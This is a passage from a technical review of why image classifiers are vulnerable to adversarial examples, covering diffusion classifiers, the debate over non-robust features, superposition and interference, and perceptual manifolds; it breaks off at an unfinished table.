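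The comparison also included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. It scored 53% at the ℓ2 limit of 1.5, better than adversarial training. Distance alone thus accounts for part of the generative model's robustness, but modelling each digit appears to add to it, since the generative model scored 80%.

Generative classifiers did much worse on photographs than on handwritten digits. Schott and colleagues' method classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary test. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained generative classifiers that were robust on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs.

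Fetaya and colleagues attribute the failure to maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to give high probability to the training images. This may go wrong because the class accounts for so little of what the model has to describe. Choosing among ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, while the raw colour values of a CIFAR-10 image take up 24,576 bits. A model can therefore describe the pixels very well while poorly capturing the few details that separate a cat from a dog. So the failure does not refute the latent-variable account, because a generative model can still have the wrong latent variables.

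### Diffusion models as classifiers

Diffusion models are a stronger test because they are much better at generating photographs. They learn to remove random noise from images, and some can use a class label to help. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) turned one into a classifier in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*. Their program adds noise to the image, uses the model to predict that noise given each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. This error approximates how unlikely the image is under each class.

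Chen and colleagues calculated how the theoretically best diffusion model would classify CIFAR-10 images. It scored 100% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. But they defined the best model as one that fits the test images as well as the training images, so it can effectively compare an altered photograph with the original. Its score therefore mostly confirms that photographs of different classes are far apart compared with the changes the attacks can make.

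The real diffusion classifier was 93.6% accurate on clean images and 35.9% accurate on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to 8/255. An ordinary network scores close to zero on such examples, so the diffusion classifier did far better, even though it never trained on them. But its score was only about half the 70.9% of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

Chen and colleagues then added a step that adjusts each image to raise its likelihood under the diffusion model, changing no colour value by more than 8/255. The complete system, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, scored 75.7% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 82.0% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. It also scored 89.5% against an attack that shifts pixels around instead of changing their colours, while networks adversarially trained on ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations scored about 5% or less.

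The latent-variable account predicts resistance to unfamiliar attacks. But the pixel-shifting attack did not reduce the plain diffusion classifier's accuracy at all, so it may have been a poor attack on this kind of model. All these figures come from a sample of only 512 test images.

The extra step accounts for much of the robustness. When Chen and colleagues put it in front of an ordinary network, the network scored 71.7% at 8/255, but this score depended heavily on randomness in the step. A less random version scored 2.3% with the ordinary network and 73.2% with the diffusion classifier, which is better evidence that the generative part matters.

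When Chen and colleagues trained a version of the diffusion network to predict labels directly, its robust accuracy was zero, so the architecture cannot explain the diffusion classifier's robustness. They suggest that learning to remove noise forces the network to use robust features. But SBGC, an earlier classifier that also uses a denoising model to calculate how likely an image is under each class, scored 95.0% on clean images and zero under attack. Evidently, neither modelling each class nor learning to remove noise is enough to make a classifier robust.

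### How strong were the attacks?

The measured robustness of diffusion-based defences depends heavily on the strength of the attack. DiffPure, for example, adds noise to an image and then removes it before an ordinary network classifies the result. Its published robust accuracy was 71.3%, but Chen and colleagues measured only 44.5% when they attacked it using exact gradients averaged over several random runs. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models, and one in which PGD with this kind of averaging was more effective.

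Chen and colleagues' main result relies on an approximation. They attacked the full system using gradients calculated as if the extra step left the image unchanged. With only one round of the step, they could also calculate exact gradients, and the two attacks gave nearly the same result, 69.5% and 69.9%. The full system uses five rounds, which needed too much memory for an exact attack. Without the extra step, AutoAttack can use the classifier's gradients directly, and these hardly vary between runs. The 35.9% without the step is therefore more reliable than the 75.7% for the full system.

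A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change a classifier's answer. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit on how quickly a diffusion classifier's output can change with its input. The paper obtained tighter guarantees by having the classifier label images with added noise. On CIFAR-10, it certified more than 80% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. No future attack can lower these figures, but they do not cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with a much larger ℓ2 norm.

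Computation is another obstacle. According to *ADBM* (2024), the Robust Diffusion Classifier needs several hundred times as much computation per image as *ADBM*'s own method, which cleans images before an ordinary network classifies them. More recent work therefore often takes features from a diffusion model instead of using it as the classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), small classifiers attached to a frozen diffusion model reached up to 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Their clean accuracy was between 71% and 82%, and they were less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

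*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a network on adversarial examples while encouraging its internal representations to match those of a diffusion model. It reports that this consistently improves robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training.

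## Experiments that relabel or filter the training data

Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images but kept an ordinary network and training method, whereas the tests of generative classifiers mostly kept the images fixed and varied the classifier. They wanted to find out whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that really predict the label. They concluded that the perturbations do, and most of the later argument about non-robust features is over how to interpret that result.

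### Weak inputs that add up

The idea came from a statistical example that Tsipras and colleagues used to prove that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong input, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d inputs are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak input is nearly useless, since its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.02y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, which is better than x₁.

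An attacker who shifts every weak input by 0.04 against the label moves the mean from 0.02y to −0.02y. The average is then correct only 2.3% of the time. The same shift barely affects x₁, which is always one unit from zero.

The Bayes-optimal classifier combines both kinds of input. It is correct about 99.2% of the time on ordinary inputs and less than 10% of the time under this attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ scores 95% in both cases. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the attacker can shift each input by at least 2η, any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

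A logistic regression can represent the optimal classifier exactly, so neither misspecification nor poor training causes the fragility here. More data would not help. The example also explains transfer, because pushing all the weak inputs against the label will fool any classifier that relies on them.

### What makes a feature useful or robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For a problem with two classes, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

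E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation δ in the allowed set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. In the example above, the attack lowers the usefulness of the rescaled average of the weak inputs from 0.89 to −0.89, but lowers that of x₁ only from 0.90 to 0.86. The two features are almost equally useful on ordinary data, so training for accuracy alone does not penalize a classifier for relying on the non-robust one.

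Whether a feature is robust also depends on how we measure the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes, centred at μ and −μ. Suppose μ = (1, 0.1), and the standard deviations along the two axes are 1 and 0.02. The sign of the first coordinate gives the right class 84% of the time. The sign of the second is nearly always right, because its mean is five standard deviations from zero. The optimal classifier therefore gives the second coordinate 250 times as much weight as the first, and a point at the centre of either class has to move only 0.104 to reach the decision boundary. That distance is small in the ℓ2 norm but is more than five standard deviations of the data in that direction.

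Ilyas et al. prove that adversarial training in this setting treats the data as more spread out than they are, which makes the classifier depend less on the narrow direction. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people choose the norm, and the data give no reason to prefer the first coordinate.

### Filtering images through a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network as a filter, because nobody can list all the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training photograph, they recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen photograph over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations. They gave the resulting image the first photograph's label.

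The starting photograph is unrelated to the label, so any pattern that the robust network ignores should no longer predict the label, assuming the adjustment does not change those patterns. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They then trained new networks on each set of images, without adversarial training, and tested them on the original test photographs.

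| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered through a robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered through an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network much more robust. The control images tend to look like the random photographs they started from, so they appear mislabelled to people, but a network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

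The robustness is real but limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the filtering and tested the result with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Much of the robustness depended on routine data augmentation. Without random flips and crops of the training images, robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget fell from 19.5% to 8.2%.

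*Discussion and Author Responses* presents the filtered images as a counterexample to any claim that gradient descent, or some other standard part of training, causes fragility regardless of the data. That is fair, but the theorems about gradient descent's bias are narrower and apply only to particular kinds of data. The filtered images also depend on adversarial training, which selected the features that survived.

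### Relabelling the perturbed images

The second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests the perturbations themselves. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training photograph, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, and then relabeled it as that class. A picture of a bird might look unchanged but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

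When Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful about cats from birds labelled "cat".

Another experiment used a fixed rule that gave every class the label of the next one in the list, so all birds became "cat" and all cats became "deer". This is a harder test, because the visible content now predicts the wrong answer. A network that learned to call anything bird-shaped a cat would do perfectly on its training images and get every ordinary bird wrong. The trained network still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. It gave only 16.2% of them the shifted label, which is the label it would have given if it had followed the visible content.

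The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead. With labels shifted by the fixed rule, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small perturbations made with the adversarially trained network evidently added too little useful information to outweigh the visible content.

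The main result also held on other images. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the networks trained with random and fixed targets scored 55% and 44%. On larger photographs of nine groups of animals, they scored 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images. It also examines networks trained to rely mainly on robust features. Their training loss includes a penalty when a perturbation of up to 4/255 changes the output probabilities.

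The experiment also gives a testable explanation of transfer. If networks share non-robust features, an architecture that learns more from one network's perturbations should also be easier to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the architectures that then scored higher on ordinary photographs. Five architectures are a small sample, but the geometric accounts did not predict this relationship.

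### Perturbations that teach nothing

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling experiment, and that no attempt at replication failed.

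But a different kind of attack produces adversarial examples with no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) attacked one network in steps that each made the target class more likely for that network and the correct class more likely for ten others. This should remove any pattern that networks generally associate with the target class.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these perturbations and with ordinary PGD. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network gave ordinary test photographs their correct labels and how often it gave them their shifted labels.

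| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels after retraining | Shifted labels after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

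Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful about the target class. Adversarial examples that transfer between networks and ones that don't therefore both exist near the same photographs, and the choice of attack determines which kind we find.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues reply that their main point still stands, because repairing a network's quirks will not make it robust while it still uses features that an attacker can reverse. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the trend among the five architectures, since they transfer poorly between networks and a network can learn little from them.

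Their reply also cites the fixed-rule result as evidence that networks learn the non-robust patterns in preference to the visible content. But this depends on the set-up. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with PGD, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7% of the time.

Nakkiran also built a problem whose data contain no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could change its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as its decision boundary bent to fit the wrong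 labels. Overfitting therefore caused the fragility, rather than a pattern that people cannot see.

Crawford and colleagues confirmed both sides of this exchange in 2026. In their replication, networks trained on images filtered through a standard network learned to classify ordinary photographs, and networks trained on images filtered through a robust one gained some robustness. The researchers also argue that the theory of non-robust features leaves out "adversarial bugs", which fool a network without adding or removing useful patterns. Their comparison of retrained copies of one network suggests that such bugs can be common at small perturbation budgets, even when nobody designs an attack to find them.

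### Leakage and copying

The high score with random targets could also arise because the perturbations slightly strengthen a visible, robust feature of the target class, which a new network could learn from. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, half of the images labelled "cat" show cats, with a value of 1.1, and half show dogs, with a value of −0.9. The average is 0.1, so the feature weakly predicts the new label.

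*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained on only these features scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs when the targets were random. Since guessing would score 10%, some of the 63.3% in the original experiment probably came from robust features. Goh considers 23.5% a weak lower bound because a deep network could extract more.

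Under the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. We would expect this, because the images labelled "cat" then all show another animal, so the robust features predict the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues say they designed the fixed rule partly to address this problem. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a more general doubt with an experiment that used no perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly, and used it to relabel the training set. Wallace then discarded every photograph the network had labelled correctly and trained a new network on the remaining 18,768. The new network classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, even though every label in its training set was wrong.

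A network's mistakes contain information about how it classifies, so a new network can learn from them. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, the new one can learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. Wallace trained a network using only pictures of clothing, labelled by a digit classifier, and it recognised 91% of handwritten digits correctly. Wallace therefore describes the relabelling experiment as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, and says that it doesn't need the perturbations to work.

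Ilyas and colleagues accept a version of this. They think useful features are passed on to the new network, and they argue that it cannot simply be copying weights, because the experiment works across different architectures. Their best argument is Nakkiran's dataset. Its labels also match the original network's answers, but a new network trained on it learns almost nothing about the correct classes. Matching labels are therefore not enough for the new network to imitate the original, and the content of the perturbations matters.

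### Does the definition pick out real patterns?

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is weaker evidence for a real pattern than the experiments. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for such features in a linear problem, telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Goh split the images into their main directions of variation and measured how useful and how robust each direction was. The least robust directions, which contained fine detail, were also the least useful, so no single direction was both useful and non-robust.

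Goh could still construct such features in two ways. One was to combine many weak, fragile directions, as in the example by Tsipras and colleagues. The other was to mix a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition, but its predictive value comes entirely from the robust part.

The weights (−9, 10) from the two-input case are a mixture of this kind. The expression −9x₁ + 10x₂ equals the average of the two inputs plus 9.5 times their difference, x₂ − x₁. The average predicts the label, and the difference is always zero in the data. The expression has a usefulness of 1, and an attacker who can move each input by 0.1 reduces it to −0.9. By the formal definition it is a useful, non-robust feature, although it contains no fragile pattern that predicts anything.

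Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a similar reason. Every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all the data, so every dataset contains non-robust features. The definition therefore cannot distinguish an unidentified latent variable from a predictive one that people do not share.

The fixed-rule experiment does better. Suppose we attack a model with weights (−9, 10) and relabel the results. The input (1, 1) becomes (1.1, 0.9) with the label −1, and (−1, −1) becomes (−1.1, −0.9) with the label +1. Gradient descent from zero would learn two negative weights from this data and get every ordinary input wrong. But a network trained on relabelled photographs gets 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, so its success is hard to attribute to mixtures like this. Ilyas and colleagues make the same argument in reply to Goh. Mixtures could still explain the result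 if ordinary training pushed every new network towards the same mixture, because the network could then recover the robust part as well.

### Other ways of learning from images

All of these experiments use networks that learn from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether the patterns are also useful to networks that learn without them. They tested three such methods:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly.
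- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

They filtered CIFAR-10 through robust and ordinary supervised networks, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained each kind of model on the filtered images. They then attached a linear classifier to each model's internal representations and tested it on ordinary photographs. To allow for differences between methods, they divided each score by the same method's score after training on the original images.

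The lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust features, although supervised learning had given 0.82 for non-robust features in the original experiments. Even 0.31 overstates what the models learned, because guessing also gives a ratio above zero. For example, if a method scores 80% after training on the original images, guessing gives a ratio of 0.125.

Li, Wang and colleagues also extracted non-robust patterns from the models that learn without labels. The table shows the resulting accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where random guessing would score 10%.

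| Source of the patterns | Supervised learning | Contrastive learning | Masked image modelling | Diffusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked image modelling | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion training | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Patterns from each learning method were most useful to that method, though only slightly so for masked image modelling. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between learning methods, even with the same architecture. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a learning method and "not real features".

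The design of the attacks explains some of the poor transfer. When Li, Wang and colleagues attacked the contrastive loss in the usual way, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed an image's representation away from its original position, lowered accuracy to 33.2%, and attacking the classification loss directly lowered it to 0.8%.

The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. Suppose again that every cat's fur has a faint ripple. A model that fills in missing patches would lose almost nothing by ignoring the ripple, because it hardly changes any pixel, but a supervised network would gain a lot from using it. The ripple would look like a shortcut for supervised learning even though it was a real property of cats. Similarly, the patterns in the fixed-rule experiment predicted the labels of new photographs, including those in CIFAR-10.1, which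 they would not do if they were an accident of one network's training.

In the Distill discussion, as Engstrom and colleagues recount, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learn to classify images from only their fine, high-frequency detail. This detail can look meaningless to people, yet it predicts the label. This evidence does not depend on attacks or on a second network to make the images.

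These results support the claim that networks use non-human latent variables, at least when they learn from labels. They count against treating every adversarial example as a mere error. But the failure of non-robust features to carry over across learning methods weakens the stronger claim that networks have found concepts any good model of photographs would contain. Robust features come much closer to that standard, since all four methods could use them.

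The experiments also don't show how a network stores these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between overlapping features. Researchers can test this explanation only by looking inside the network.

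## Measurements of concepts inside networks

Two recent lines of research look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks represent concepts. Work on superposition studies how a layer stores its features, and work on perceptual manifolds measures the full range of images that a network confidently classifies as a given concept, such as a cat.

### How overlapping features interfere

Researchers who study the insides of networks often assume that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activity. If feature i is active to degree aᵢ and its direction is fᵢ, a vector of length 1, the layer's activity is

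h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ

The next layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with fⱼ:

fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ)

The sum on the right is the interference from other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a layer with n dimensions can have at most n such directions, so superposition always causes some interference.

Interference does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. Even in the best arrangement, two features typically overlap by about 0.2. If three other features are fully active and their contributions have random signs, they change the reading of feature j by about 0.35. The network can learn a threshold that filters out changes of this size.

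An attacker can get past the threshold with many small changes. If the attacker can change every feature by 0.05, changing feature j shifts its reading by only 0.05, but changing each of the other 99 in the direction that raises the reading shifts it by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.99. Feature j then looks fully active when it is absent. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic for pixels.

The advantage is much smaller if the limit is on the ℓ2 length of the change. The attacker then shifts the reading only twice as far by spreading a change over the other 99 features as by putting a change of the same length entirely into feature j. One crowded layer may therefore not be enough to explain extreme fragility. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* argues that the effect builds up across layers, because false activity in one layer becomes input to the next.

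### Toy models with too little room

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis, who wrote that paper, tested the idea on small models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden values and try to reconstruct all 100. They trained 30 models that differed in how often each feature was active, from always to one time in ten. When features are rarely active, interference between them causes less error, so the models store more of them. Their attack changed each input by one gradient step, a tenth as long as the average input, to make the reconstruction worse.

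The models that packed in more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. With an older attack that targets one output feature at a time, the correlation was about 0.99. The main exception was when the models stored features in opposite pairs, so that each feature interfered with only one other. Vulnerability dropped in that case, even though the models stored more features than they had dimensions.

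Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarially trained models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models trained on equally sparse data. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had twice as much interference on average as the robust one. The robust models were also often more robust than their superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters too. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) studies the reduction in superposition with the same toy model.

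The first of these interventions has a weakness, because making features rarer changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make a model look more robust, so the true effect of superposition may be larger than they measured.

### Classes that share a bottleneck

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead of reconstruction. Each input contains some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input into m hidden values and calculates a score for each class from them. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recalculate the correct class after every perturbation and count an error only when the network got the perturbed input wrong.

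Let W be the matrix that squeezes the input and w_c the direction that the network uses to read class c. Then the most effective ℓ2 perturbation for raising the score of class t above that of class s is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For example, suppose the network stores three classes in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. The best attack to make class 2 score higher than class 1 lowers the evidence for class 1 by one unit, raises the evidence for class 2 by one unit and lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 units. The largest change is to class 3, even though the attack only aims to change the order of classes 1 and 2. If the third direction were (1, 1)/√2 instead, evidence for class 3 would affect both scores equally, so the attack would not change it.

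The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But the two would agree even if no features overlapped, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

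Removing the superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many hidden dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any attack budget they tried. The number of classes per dimension mattered more than the total number of classes. At one attack budget, robust accuracy was 87.2% for a network with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% for one with eight classes in two dimensions.

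The same set-up offers an explanation of transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained many networks with seven classes in two dimensions and varied how the inputs were correlated:

- When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred.
- When classes tended to be active in pairs, the arrangements were somewhat more alike, and 33% transferred.
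- When the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly the same apart from a rotation, and 98% transferred.

A rotation leaves all the overlaps unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Networks trained on the same data could therefore share weaknesses without sharing a hidden pattern that predicts the label. Correlations in the data can lead different networks to the same arrangement, which also suggests how attacks could transfer between networks even when the variables are unidentified.

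### Does more room help image networks?

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, with a bottleneck just before the class scores. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine similarity between two class directions. The third column gives a correlation that measures how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other eight classes.

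| Hidden values for ten classes | Overlap | Prediction of side effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In one example, an attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. This is partly because the network has two hidden values and all ten scores depend on them, so the attack cannot change one score without changing others in a fixed pattern.

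The last column is a problem for the superposition account. Overlap fell by four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the narrowest network still classified about 20% correctly under attack, and the widest about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a lack of capacity does not explain the fragility, because accuracy under attack stayed flat as the bottleneck narrowed, while accuracy on clean, blurred and noisy images fell. That seems right, but the same figures also suggest that overlap between the class directions is not the main cause.

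Networks without a bottleneck can become crowded too. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened weight decay, which keeps weights small, the last layer effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29. The overlaps then predicted the attacks' side effects better, with the correlation rising from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that the structure of the attacks changed, but it doesn't show that the networks became easier to fool.

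When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the class directions ended up about equally spaced, but their order varied from run to run, so a shared arrangement of classes could not explain transfer between such networks. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

### Looking for superposition in earlier layers

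The damaging overlaps could still be in earlier layers, where nobody knows the true features. Researchers estimate those features with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large set of directions and approximates each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of the image network ResNet18, using copies adversarially trained at different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust copies more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition.

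*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* identifies no other change that would lower the reconstruction error, but there is at least one. If a layer's activity varies in fewer directions, a short sum can describe it better even when no features overlap. The paper also describes the evidence as limited because of untested confounds.

Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Attacks that work through interference should have this effect. But the autoencoder learned its dictionary from ordinary images, so it might use more features to describe any unfamiliar pattern of activity.

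Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with another measure. They calculated each dictionary feature's share of the total activity, pᵢ, and then an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. A layer is in superposition when this count, F, is greater than its number of neurons. In toy models with known features, estimates based on this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

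If superposition causes fragility, adversarial training should lower F. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. On ten-class problems, F fell by up to 60% in small networks, but on two-class problems it as much as doubled. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. The rise disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

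These results contradict the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. They do not rule out interference as a cause, because F measures how widely activity is spread among features, not how their directions overlap. A wide network could add features and still arrange them to be harder to exploit.

An experiment would settle this if it reduced the overlap between features in an image network's hidden layers directly, without adversarial training, and then attacked the network. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to control superposition in a real network. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trains language models so that their features are closer to perpendicular, but leaves open whether this would also make the models more robust.

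### Right concepts in faulty storage

If superposition causes adversarial examples, a network may have the right concepts and only store them badly. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, the network's class scores estimate the same quantities that define the correct answer, so it doesn't need different concepts. Its adversarial examples disappear when it has enough room to store the ones it has.

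The toy network is still misspecified in the strict sense, because no setting of its weights can apply the rule exactly with so few hidden values. But its latent variables are human ones. The latent-variable account tends to treat being misspecified and having non-human latent variables as one claim, but a model can have the right concepts and still be misspecified because it is too small to represent them separately.

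The two problems are harder to separate in an image network, because a direction that we label "cat" could both represent the wrong concept and overlap with other directions. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, and that this is why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples. If so, superposition and non-robust features could both be part of the explanation.

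### How many images count as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues measure what a network's concept includes, rather than how the network stores it. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images, meaningful or not, that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

To sample this set, they start with an image of random static and repeatedly adjust its pixels, within the allowed range, to raise the network's confidence in the class until it passes 90%. They collect a million images this way for each class.

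They then calculated how many dimensions the samples fill. The covariance matrix of the samples has an eigenvalue λ for each main direction of variation, equal to the variance in that direction. The participation ratio combines these into one number:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one direction has a variance of 1 and another 99 have 0.01 each, the ratio is about 3.9, because each low-variance direction adds little to it.

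The table compares the results with photographs of the same kind. The CLIP model scores how well an image matches a caption, so Salvatore and colleagues used a minimum matching score in place of 90% confidence. For the ImageNet network, they lowered the confidence threshold to 80%.

| Network and class | Values per image | Participation ratio, network's samples | Participation ratio, photographs |
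|---|---|---|---|
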